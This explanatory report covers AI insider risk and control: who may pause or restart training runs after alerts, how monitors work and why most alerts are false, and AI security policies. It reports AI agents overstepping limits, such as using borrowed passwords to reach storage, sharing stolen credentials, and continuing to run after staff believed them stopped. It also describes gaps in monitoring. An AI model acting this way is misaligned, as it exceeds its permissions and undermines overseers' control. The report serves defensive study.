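Influence is the hardest thing to judge from outside. OpenAI's Preparedness lead is supposed to "align on implementation plans and tradeoffs" with Security, Infrastructure, Research and Legal. That could describe someone whose advice other departments routinely follow, or someone who struggles to get their attention. The job description makes the lead responsible for executing technical work, but lists no power to stop a training run or overrule a research team that finds a control too slow.

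## Who decides when an alert comes in?

Someone has to respond to an alert about an insider before anyone knows how serious it is. Decision rights are the rules on who receives the alert, who must respond, who can stop a training run or suspend an employee, and who can let the work start again. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after an accurate alert. A rule that made stopping the default might have led them to stop it.

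Stopping and restarting call for different rules. A short pause is usually easy to undo, so a company can let a fairly junior person order one at three in the morning. A restart can wait for office hours, and whoever approves it should know what caused the alert, which the person on call often doesn't know.

### An employee copies files

This case and the next are invented, and companies will differ in the details. Suppose a security tool flags a researcher's laptop at 9 p.m. because it is sending 3,000 files from another project's folder to a personal cloud account.

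The alert goes to the detection and response engineer on call, who sees that the upload is still running and blocks it. The engineer shouldn't need permission for this, because blocking an upload doesn't accuse anyone. The engineer then saves the logs and passes the case to the insider risk team.

The investigator needs facts that the security team doesn't have. Personnel staff know whether the researcher has resigned or just changed teams. A senior researcher can say whether the folder holds a valuable training recipe or old meeting notes. The investigator should consult lawyers before reading private messages or interviewing the researcher, because a mistake could break employment or privacy law. Few other people should know about the inquiry, since the researcher may be innocent, and a guilty one who heard about it might destroy evidence.

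Suspension affects someone's job, so personnel staff and a senior manager would normally make the decision, on legal advice. Security then disables the researcher's accounts and badge, ideally just as the researcher is told. If a manager turns out to have asked for the copy, personnel and security have to restore access and explain themselves to a colleague they wrongly suspected.

Alignment staff are involved only if the researcher used an AI agent to collect the files. Someone then has to establish whether the agent followed instructions or went further on its own.

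### An agent borrows a credential

Suppose a coding agent is assigned to fix a failing test. It finds an engineer's password in a configuration file and uses it to open another team's storage. A monitoring system flags this at 2.10 a.m. and pages a security engineer and the researcher responsible for the agent's work.

The security engineer can immediately pause the agent and cancel the password. The researcher can say whether the task legitimately needed that storage, which the engineer probably can't.

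If it didn't, security staff look for an attacker's hidden instructions in the material the agent had read. Alignment staff read the agent's reasoning and run the same task again several times to see how often the model does this. If it happens often, the fault is probably in the model, and somebody has to decide whether to stop every agent running on it. Stopping them all could interrupt the work of hundreds of people.

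Lawyers join if the password opened another company's system, because someone then has to tell that company. Personnel staff have little to do unless an employee told the agent to use the password.

The restart is the harder decision because cancelling the password closes one route, but the same model may find another, as OpenAI's agents did within about a day of the restart on 7 July. Whoever approves the restart therefore needs security staff to confirm that the route is closed and alignment staff to explain why the model used it.

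### OpenAI's rules since July 2026

OpenAI set out new rules for agents in August, which don't cover suspending employees. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes monitoring in several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If they find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

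Under the new rule, responders must show that nothing is wrong to keep an expensive run going, whereas they would usually have to show that something is wrong before interrupting it. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The new rule would have set a limit of half an hour, provided the alert counted as severe.

That condition matters because the duty to pause applies only to the most severe alerts. OpenAI's technical report says the company is developing severity levels for behaviour such as trying to get around a boundary or coordinating with other agents without permission. Whoever sets those levels decides in advance which alerts allow responders to let a run continue. Network scanning by agents in a hacking test, the subject of the June alert, could plausibly be rated above or below the threshold for a pause.

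Thirty minutes may also be too long. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses anything. On 11 July, its agents took 29 minutes to go from uploading a rigged dataset to Hugging Face to sharing that company's live credentials on their message board. OpenAI is building a system to end evaluations if nobody answers the page quickly, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without any human decision.

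The rules cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and evaluations, when either involves tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the more powerful Astra models, OpenAI monitors all work that involves tools. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models, which gives research teams an ongoing reason to want less monitoring.

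OpenAI hasn't explained what happens if the three teams disagree. Its technical report gives paged responders "the option to end the relevant experiments", which suggests that one team could act alone, but the report doesn't say so explicitly.

#### Who approves a restart?

The technical report lists "approving restoration" among the decisions that a new protocol will clarify, but does not name who will give that approval. On 28 August, two days after the report came out, OpenAI restarted a large training run that it had paused. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but does not say who judged that the run met them.

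An earlier case better shows what a restart should involve. OpenAI withdrew access to a model built for long tasks after limited internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), before restoring partial access the company built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, began monitoring whole sequences of actions, and gave users more control.

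### Powers with no named owner

Two months before OpenAI announced its rules, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), from the University of Oxford, SaferAI and elsewhere, had looked for gaps of this kind across the industry. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, they borrowed methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, where accidents can happen even when no single part has failed. They described a generic AI developer, based on laws and on documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. For each safety measure, they asked who carries it out, what it acts on, and how that person learns whether it worked.

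They identified 21 such measures. Four had no publicly named owner:

- keeping the policy on what a model may access up to date
- assessing the risk of catastrophe from internal use and summarising it every quarter
- pausing or restricting a model, or moving its work to a weaker but trusted model or to people
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

Carlucci and colleagues caution that the companies may have assigned these jobs without disclosing it. But their method may also make the industry look better prepared than it is. The generic developer can include a safety measure that only one of the companies has described, so a real company could have more gaps than the generic developer does.

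They also found that an executive-level safety officer can put a model into temporary internal use before a full audit, but that no named role can reverse that decision. This seems a little overstated, because in their own table the same officer can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The narrower gap is that nobody outside can tell who would make the decision a serious alert calls for, which is to withdraw at short notice a model already in use. OpenAI's August rules partly fill this gap by naming the teams that should pause a run, but not who has the final say.

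An organisation can act too late even when it is clear who decides. One scenario in the analysis is "procedural delay", in which the right person sees the need to stop an agent but the organisation takes so long to decide that stopping it no longer helps. OpenAI's five and a half hours on 19 July may be an example, although responders probably needed some of that time to work out what was happening.

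Alerts can also become less useful through changes that may each be sensible. Staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, exceptions to permissions pile up, and the same few reviewers get more and more work. All of these changes reduce the margin for error. Carlucci and colleagues inferred this pattern from public documents and didn't observe it inside a company.

Their table also shows a weakness in reports from staff. The public documents describe how an employee can report worrying behaviour by a model, but not how that employee learns what came of the report. With such feedback, the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May might have discovered that the leaders handling the July incident didn't know about it.

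Carlucci and colleagues propose that developers publish summary figures, such as the time from alert to intervention, and give a designated auditor the full data in confidence. For judging whether a company can stop an agent in time, those figures would be more useful than the name of the person in charge.

### Advisers, boards and outside reviewers

People on call don't decide whether to release a model or how long to hold back a major training run. At OpenAI these questions go to the Safety Advisory Group, internal safety leaders who oversee the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. The group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

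OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent oversight committee led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Fortune (2025) reported that a year later his oversight became a key part of the agreements under which California and Delaware let OpenAI adopt a new business structure.

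Kolter has testified in court that the committee twice formally requested a delay to a model and met no pushback. At other times, its requests for more information also caused delays. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that has criticised OpenAI's restructuring, finds this encouraging but notes that outsiders know little about when and why the committee stepped in. It also sees the Hugging Face incident as a warning sign about the committee's independence.

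A board committee can influence releases, restarts and the rules that on-call staff follow, but it can't respond to an alert within 30 minutes. One such committee oversaw OpenAI's review of the incident, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). This role was awkward because the committee was already supposed to oversee the practices under review.

In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano to its board. He is an AI safety researcher who had worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

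Outsiders currently have little to verify. OpenAI engaged the security company CrowdStrike to check the main findings of its investigation and suggest improvements, while METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour. All three arrived after the damage, and none was there to stop a run. METR's review of OpenAI's internal monitoring, published in October, found gaps in coverage, which OpenAI has since extended.

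The terms of that review limit what the public can learn from it. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. The reviewers also had not verified OpenAI's fixes.

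The earlier investigation by Wijk and colleagues had some independence from OpenAI, since the investigators published an explanation of the agents' motives that differed from the company's. A reader commenting on the investigation argued that it had none, because OpenAI could refuse future access to reviewers it disliked. That possibility does give reviewers who want to return a reason to be tactful.

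### When the people who can stop a run need it to succeed

A research team's reputation depends on the models it produces, so every pause sets the team back. Pauses also cost the company money. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, cites experts who estimate that the computing for the Hugging Face intrusion investigation alone cost $4 million to $15 million. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, described the leading companies as "locked in a race" in an interview for WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She asked whether the public can trust them to weigh the risks properly with a competitor close behind.

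OpenAI has nevertheless stopped work several times. The pause it announced in August was, according to Forlini, the first time it had paused parts of its development over safety. In late September it delayed another model and paused that model's training and testing. These decisions count in its favour, but the August pause followed a very public break-in, when carrying on would have been hard to defend. The withdrawal of the long-task model may be better evidence of its willingness to stop, because the problems had appeared in limited internal use. *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, by Mowshowitz, quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this slowed the company down. Mowshowitz replied that it was bad news that this counted as good news.

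Excluding researchers from these decisions would remove the conflict of interest, but it would also exclude the people most likely to recognise a false alarm. Companies face a similar trade-off over where to put their risk experts. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI moved work on biological and cyber risks into the teams that build its systems. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the Preparedness team. Such a move could keep a central team from becoming a place where warnings "go to be filed rather than acted on", but it may also leave risk staff reporting to managers whose projects they ought to delay.

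Companies could also give the decision to AI agents, which have no careers to protect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that senior people still make the most consequential decisions, but it expects competition to push companies towards delegating those too. Anthropic's monitors already flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people read about 50. The company has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so human approval is an obvious place to save time. But an agent that can approve a restart could be a copy of the model that caused the alert.

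The conflict of interest probably matters less in the first half hour, when the default is to pause and a short pause does little harm, than when people have time to decide which alerts count as severe and when a paused run is safe to resume. One remedy would be to let any paged team stop a run but require someone outside research to agree before it restarts. OpenAI has not said whether its new protocol will work that way.

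## Which defences against people also work against AI agents?

Requiring a second person to approve a risky step, such as restarting a paused training run, is an old defence against human insiders. It belongs to personnel security, the discipline of managing risk from people with access. Some of its other methods work better on AI agents than on people, while some rely on things an agent doesn't have, such as a reputation or a fear of prison.

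*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides personnel security methods into those an organisation uses before it trusts someone, those it uses afterwards, and foundations such as governance and culture. Martin once ran the British government body that is now the NPSA, and Mercer researches AI agents at the Alan Turing Institute. They admit that there is limited evidence that many standard methods work even on people, so a defence regarded as proven may just have been used for a long time.

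The US government follows a similar sequence. It vets people before they start, controls and monitors their access while they work, and has plans ready for when something goes wrong anyway. Steve Kelly, who spent more than 20 years at the FBI, mostly on cyber investigations, described this approach to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research in the fireside chat *Control & Computer Security* (2025).

### Screening

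An investigator checking someone for a US security clearance may examine the person's history back to age 18 and interview the neighbours. The investigator is trying to find out whether the candidate is competent, law-abiding and free of problems that an outsider could exploit. Kelly acknowledges that the investigator's conclusion may be wrong.

None of these checks applies directly to a model, but Martin and Mercer suggest some rough counterparts. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's purpose and test results, is a kind of CV. The training data is the counterpart of a candidate's associates. A model has no criminal record, though a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute could start keeping one.

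These counterparts are most useful to a company that buys a model from someone else. An AI developer chooses its own model's training data and writes the model's documentation, so it already knows far more about the model's past than any employer knows about a recruit, but it doesn't know what the training produced.

Developers have the clearest advantage in testing. A model has no constitutional rights, so they can tempt it to misbehave as often as they like. By contrast, Kelly says it would be highly unusual for the government to pick an employee at random and try to buy secrets from them. Investigators would need reasonable suspicion first, and they could be accused of entrapment. Fake phishing emails are acceptable, but he has never heard of anyone losing their job for falling for one.

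Stings on people are also expensive. Shlegeris compared a model to an employee who lives for a million years, whose employer could run stings for a thousand years and use only a thousandth of the employee's working life. The results also apply to every copy of the model.

A model may behave differently outside the tests. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that no test before deployment can detect an agent that misbehaves only in deployment. This is true by definition, because the survey defines the threat as an agent that passes the tests. A real misaligned model might be less consistent and fail some of them. But the survey is right that passing doesn't prove a model is safe. During limited internal use of its model for long tasks, OpenAI found failures that its earlier tests had missed.

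That case also shows the value of a probationary period. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with partners in the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving agents more access and autonomy in stages, and withdrawing both after failures.

A clearance for a model should also expire sooner than one for a person. People usually change slowly, whereas a developer can replace a model or rewrite its instructions in an afternoon. Martin and Mercer warn of "prompt-rot", in which well-meaning developers keep adjusting an agent's instructions until its behaviour changes. They also worry about upgrades that get less scrutiny than the original system. A sensible rule would be to repeat the screening after every significant change, as well as at the regular intervals that Graves proposes.

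Some employers also use psychological assessments, since traits such as narcissism are associated with a slightly higher risk of harmful behaviour in people. Attempts to measure a model's personality have given patchy results. However, Martin and Mercer cite research that seems useful to a security team, suggesting that models trained to follow instructions, a quality that makes them good assistants, tend to be easier to manipulate.

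### Limited access

Least privilege is probably the defence that transfers best, because it doesn't depend on understanding the insider at all.

People resent such limits. Kelly couldn't take his phone into the secure office where he worked, and he never worked from home during the Covid pandemic. He says many security mistakes come from staff taking shortcuts to get their work done. Shlegeris gave the example of Edward Snowden, who obtained colleagues' passwords by claiming he needed them for his job at the National Security Agency. Kelly replied that a borrowed password would no longer be enough, because every secure network now requires another proof of identity.

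A company can impose limits on AI agents that would be inconvenient enough to make its engineers resign. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving every agent its own identity, with credentials that expire when the job ends. They also recommend keeping a register of approved agents and denying access to any agent not on it. OpenAI's shared Artifactory login went against the most basic of these recommendations, a separate identity for each agent.

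Agents, like people, tend to gain access over time, which security staff call privilege creep. People often keep their old permissions when they change jobs. Martin and Mercer point out that an agent might persuade a manager that it can't finish a task without more access. The manager may have no easy way to tell whether that is true.

The joint guidance describes how this could go wrong. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to contracts, email and payments, and reviews its permissions only once. Other agents come to trust whatever it produces. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because they record a trusted agent doing its usual work.

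The agencies' broader advice is to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. AI developers already go well beyond that by using agents for research, model training and security. They can still follow the advice on identities and credentials, but the agencies wrote it to supplement caution about which tasks agents should be given.

### Separation of duties

Many organisations don't let anyone complete a dangerous action alone. For example, one engineer writes a code change and another approves it, or one clerk requests a payment and another releases it. This works because two people seldom have the same motive for wrongdoing, and each would risk their career by joining in.

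A company can divide work between agents in the same way. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separate roles for planning, reading information and taking action. They recommend that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve those with high stakes. The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need a person's approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt its own actions.

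AI agents that check each other's work may be copies of one model, which weakens the check. Suppose a reviewer misses one bad change in ten. Two reviewers who make unrelated mistakes would both miss only one in a hundred, but if the second is a copy of the first and has the same blind spots, they could still both miss almost one in ten. Martin and Mercer therefore recommend that models from different vendors check each other's work, much as colleagues notice each other's odd behaviour. An AI developer might hesitate to show its most secret research to a competitor's model. It could instead use an older model of its own, though one with similar training may share some of the same flaws.

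Adding a person helps only if the person's judgement is independent of the agent's. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares the analysis of a fictional company, RobotCorp, with the NPSA's guidance on human insiders. The analysis had considered sabotage by an AI system, but not that the system might influence staff, make a malicious employee more skilled or help an outsider get in. A company that lists its human and AI risks separately could easily make the same mistake.

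An agent can even remove an existing separation between people. In another example from the joint guidance, an employee outside the IT department asks a software-update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The employee doesn't have permission to delete those logs, but the agent does, so it deletes them. The company could have prevented this by checking the employee's permissions as well as the agent's.

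### Observation

Governments with sensitive secrets assume that screening has failed somewhere. Kelly says the US set up insider threat programmes across its agencies after Chelsea Manning's disclosures to WikiLeaks, and that Snowden's leaks came during that reform. Each programme is a small team with access to many sources of data. Kelly thinks the team should be slightly independent of the security department, as a company's auditors are independent of its managers. AI companies have a similar reason to keep the people who monitor agents out of the research teams that depend on those agents.

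The warning signs are much the same for agents as for people. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ lists "all of the usual insider things", such as opening unusual resources or attempting operations that don't fit the role. A company can also record far more of an agent's work than of an employee's, with fewer privacy objections. For many agents, the record includes the reasoning they write as they work.

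But normal behaviour is harder to establish for an agent than for a person. The same request can lead to different actions on different days, and an agent may create other agents to handle parts of the job. Agents also work so fast that the damage may be done before a person reads the log.

#### Why most alerts are false

Harmful sessions are probably rare, so even an accurate monitor can flag far more harmless sessions than harmful ones. Suppose a company's agents complete one million sessions a day and 10 of them are harmful. The monitor detects 90 per cent of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Each day it would flag about 9 harmful sessions and 1,000 harmless ones.

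If 10 of a day's million sessions are harmful, the monitor will catch nine of them, but it will also flag about 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. If a person takes 10 minutes to review each alert, the day's 1,009 alerts will take about 168 hours, or 21 people reading for eight hours without a break.

The false-alarm rate makes most of the difference, as the table shows for the same monitor.

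| Harmless sessions flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Alerts that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | 100 | 8% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 9 | 10 | 47% | 3 hours |

Catching more of the harmful sessions would not reduce the reviewers' workload. A monitor that caught all 10 would still produce 1,000 false alerts, and reviewers who see a hundred false alerts for every real one may start to dismiss every alert.

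A company can usually reduce false alarms by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor then misses more harmful sessions. If cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent lowered detection from 90 to 60 per cent, reviewers would have only 106 alerts to read each day, but the monitor would miss four harmful sessions a day instead of one. A second check on each alert can reduce both false alarms and missed sessions, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the monitor.

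The same arithmetic applies to people. The US government has about four million clearance holders, and a test that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them would put 4,000 innocent people under suspicion. A false alarm about an agent does much less harm. No employer could suspend flagged staff for review every day, but the company in the example could automatically pause every flagged session until someone had reviewed it, interrupting only about one session in a thousand.

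OpenAI has published figures on the monitoring of its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that in five months the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from OpenAI's own deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. The moderate alerts amount to at most about 0.01 per cent of sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team could read carefully.

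The figures don't show how many harmful sessions the monitor missed. OpenAI says the monitor caught everything that employees had reported separately, and more. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, and they might not notice the most worrying behaviour.

Anthropic's monitors are evidently set to flag much more. Reading all of the roughly 100,000 transcripts they flag each week, at 10 minutes each, would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to choose the few that people read, and the safety of the arrangement depends largely on how well it chooses.

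### Support

Personnel security also includes looking after employees, which practitioners call aftercare. Kelly describes employees who were trustworthy when they joined but changed after a relationship broke down, debts built up or they became disillusioned with the organisation. An employer that notices early can offer counselling, a different manager or help with money, which is kinder and costs less than waiting until something is stolen.

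An agent has no debts or marriage, and Martin and Mercer observe that AI systems don't take out grievances against their managers. They also suggest, a little playfully, that telling some models they are happy, loyal employees might make them more trustworthy, but they cite no test of this. Even if it worked, an attacker who could write to the agent could presumably tell it something else.

A more practical form of support is to remove the conditions that lead agents to misbehave, such as the missing files and unsolved tasks that preceded the Hugging Face intrusion. An agent has less reason to break the rules if it can report a broken task and stop without losing its reward, just as an employee does if their manager will listen to bad news.

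Supporting a person can build loyalty that lasts for years, but an agent that starts each session afresh carries nothing over from good treatment in the last one. The developer therefore has to improve the agent's training, its instructions or the task itself.

### Investigation

Investigators can't see what a suspect is thinking, so they rely on interviews, financial records and sometimes polygraphs, none of which is dependable. Graves recounts that Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed polygraphs while living far beyond his visible means. Robert Hanssen spied from inside the FBI for more than two decades, and the bureau identified him only after a Russian source supplied evidence.

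Agents are much easier to examine than people. Investigators can pause an agent, copy it and put the copy back in the situation where the trouble began. They can repeat this as many times as they like, changing one detail each time to find out what made the difference. They can also study the training data and inspect part of the model's internal activity. Graves argues that an institution with these options will find it hard to justify not using them.

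These investigations still have limits. A copy may respond differently if it recognises the investigation as a test. A misaligned agent also has no payments to trace and no foreign handler who might be persuaded to talk, which are what exposed Ames and Hanssen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that when several agents have each done part of a task, fragmented records can make it hard to tell which one caused the error.

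An organisation that finds the culprit must also trace the work the culprit affected. Graves wants intelligence agencies to be able to identify every report an unreliable agent helped to write, so that they can reopen the judgements based on it. The equivalent at an AI developer would be a list of the code, test results and training data that the agent had touched. Copies of one model may have worked on nearly all of the developer's projects, whereas a human saboteur might have worked on only a few.

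### Sanction

Punishment protects an organisation mainly by discouraging people who haven't yet done anything. Martin and Mercer describe employers that advertise their defences so that anyone considering an insider attack thinks they are likely to be caught. Other engineers can draw a similar lesson from a prison term like Linwei Ding's.

There is no good reason to expect deterrence to work on an agent, which has no savings, family or liberty to lose. Martin and Mercer propose deterring outsiders instead, by persuading them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an agent will fail and become public. That might deter some of the people behind compromised agents, but it can't affect a misaligned agent, because nobody outside is directing it.

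A developer can penalise bad behaviour in training, but this changes the model rather than deterring it. The change depends on the training rewarding the right things, which OpenAI's training did not always do.

Responsibility therefore has to rest with people. Martin and Mercer say it is unclear whether anyone can hold an AI system accountable, and that there is no agreement on who should answer for it instead. The joint guidance tells organisations to settle this in their policies before something goes wrong. A manager who answers for an agent's actions has a reason to question its requests for more access, which may be the closest a company can get to deterrence.

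Suspension can work against AI agents as well as people, because it removes the opportunity to do harm. Shlegeris recalled that the FBI moved Hanssen to a job without access to sensitive information before arresting him. A company needs no such pretext with an agent, and can automatically withdraw its permissions the moment it leaves its assigned task. A mistaken suspension is also easier to accept, because the company owes the agent no apology or back pay. Pistillo and colleagues want rules written in advance on which behaviour should lead to suspension.

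Suspension gets much harder when the fault lies in the model. Shlegeris said the company would then suspect all its employees at once, and that it is hard to "simultaneously fire everybody". He thought the closest human case might be finding that a whole department was compromised. Kelly couldn't say how the government would deal with that, but called it a horrible situation.

The company might also be relying on the suspect model to write its code and read its security alerts, so switching the model off could weaken its defences when it needs them most. Kelly compares planning for this to preparing for a hurricane or a ransomware attack, when an organisation decides beforehand how to keep working. An AI developer's plan might include an older model that staff trust more and a list of jobs that people could take back for a week. A company that has never practised such a plan will be tempted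 to leave a suspect model running.

### Departure

Employees are a particular risk around the time they leave, as Ding's case and xAI's allegations against Xuechen Li suggest. Employers respond by closing accounts, collecting laptops and badges, and reminding people of the agreements they signed. They can't take back what a researcher remembers, which may be the most valuable part of an algorithmic insight.

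An AI agent can retain much less information than a departing employee. It does not leave to work for a rival, and when a session ends it keeps only what someone has stored in notes, files or the training data of a later model. A company that controls those stores can erase an agent's memory, which no employer can do to a researcher.

But the company also has to know what is still running. An agent may leave behind a working password, a scheduled job or other agents it started. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regularly comparing the register of approved agents with those actually running. Companies rarely need a check like this for employees, because people don't keep working there after they are dismissed. OpenAI needed one for its AI in July 2026, when a version of its research model was still running after staff had reported stopping that work.

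## What do company policies and laws require?

AI developers choose most of their own defences against insiders. They describe some of these in published safety policies, which they can rewrite. California and the European Union have added legal duties, but both largely let each company decide which attackers it should be able to withstand. Independent checks on whether the defences work are less common.

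### Anthropic's 2025 security standard

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic worried that its models could soon give serious help to people with basic scientific training who wanted to build weapons of mass destruction. It hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it couldn't rule it out. One part of ASL-3 limits what users can get from the model, and the other, the security standard, protects the model's weights from theft.

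Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists the attackers that the security standard covers, including activist hackers, criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, "basic insiders" and state-sponsored groups that attack indiscriminately. The standard excludes state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, about ten other groups with similar resources, insiders compromised by a state, and "sophisticated insiders".

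"Sophisticated" here refers to access, not skill. A basic insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, and a sophisticated insider has standing access or can request it for a limited time. A skilled hacker in the marketing department is therefore basic, while a careless junior engineer who can request an hour's access to one of those systems is sophisticated.

The policy originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, and called this a minor revision. The new wording may have been more realistic, but it meant Anthropic no longer promised to protect the weights from the employees best placed to steal them.

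Anthropic still has defences against those employees. Anyone who needs the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access is temporary. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the limit were one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The exclusion means Anthropic doesn't promise these measures would be enough.

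#### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run Claude in their data centres, so some of their staff can access machines that hold its weights. Google also competes with Anthropic. This led to a dispute about what the standard promises.

Critics pointed out that the standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams working for the three hosts. An executive at one of the hosts could let such a team into the building. An Anthropic employee replied that this threat was out of scope, because people with authorised access are insiders whoever pays them, and those with access to the weights are sophisticated insiders.

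CISA's definition supports the employee's reading because it is based on access. But the standard's own wording favours the critics. Its list of attackers includes "internal employees", and a footnote to that phrase defines basic and sophisticated insiders. The standard also treats hosts separately, as third parties that must have their own insider threat protections. One critic estimated that the employee's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, whereas outside readers had imagined 50 to 100. These figures are guesses, but they show that one undefined word can greatly change how many people the promise excludes.

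The two sides disagreed less about the danger. The same critic saw about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three hosts would think a theft worth attempting within a year. Others thought even that was far too high, since the theft would be a serious crime and could ruin the host's business. The employee said the standard was mainly meant to stop individuals and small terrorist groups, and offered to push for clearer wording. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, without saying whom they must work for.

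Suppliers' staff have since caused a real incident, though it didn't involve the weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several models, including Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was reachable for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report of the same name. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

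### RAND's security levels

RAND's five levels for protecting weights offer a way to compare companies. Each describes the attackers that a system should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks with moderate effort |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking organisations on standard operations |
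| 5 | The most capable of those organisations on their top-priority operations |

Insiders first appear at level 3. An insider recruited and equipped by a foreign state presumably belongs at level 4 or 5, because they have the state's resources.

RAND's level 3 and Anthropic's ASL-3 have similar names but different standards for protection against insiders. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay on AI security policy, puts the leading developers at roughly RAND's level 3. That is hard to reconcile with *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, which says the company still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from its security commitments, and that no leading developer can currently withstand them. If level 3 includes protection against an engineer with access to the weights, Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it.

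In other respects Anthropic is ahead of level 3. It lets only approved software run on staff devices, which *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts as a level 4 measure. It also limits outgoing data, which is a step towards another level 4 measure, but level 4 requires hardware to enforce the limits and Anthropic uses network controls. Rating a company with a single level can therefore hide the weakness that matters most for insider risk.

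### The companies' current promises

#### Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own because less careful competitors might overtake it.

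Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, treats AI models as possible insiders. The company plans to reach an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would keep logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)". The policy links this plan to the point at which AI can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

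The policy's strictest provisions about people are recommendations for the industry. At that same point, a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access couldn't use its AI to cause a catastrophe. The controls would have to apply to everyone, including the chief executive. The policy also recommends security roughly equal to RAND's level 4. Anthropic hopes to lead the industry in such practices but doesn't guarantee that it will take either measure.

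In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain, since Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then judges that argument itself. This fairly describes how the company makes decisions, but the policy does commit it to publishing regular risk reports, which have revealed failures that a company concerned only with its reputation might have kept quiet.

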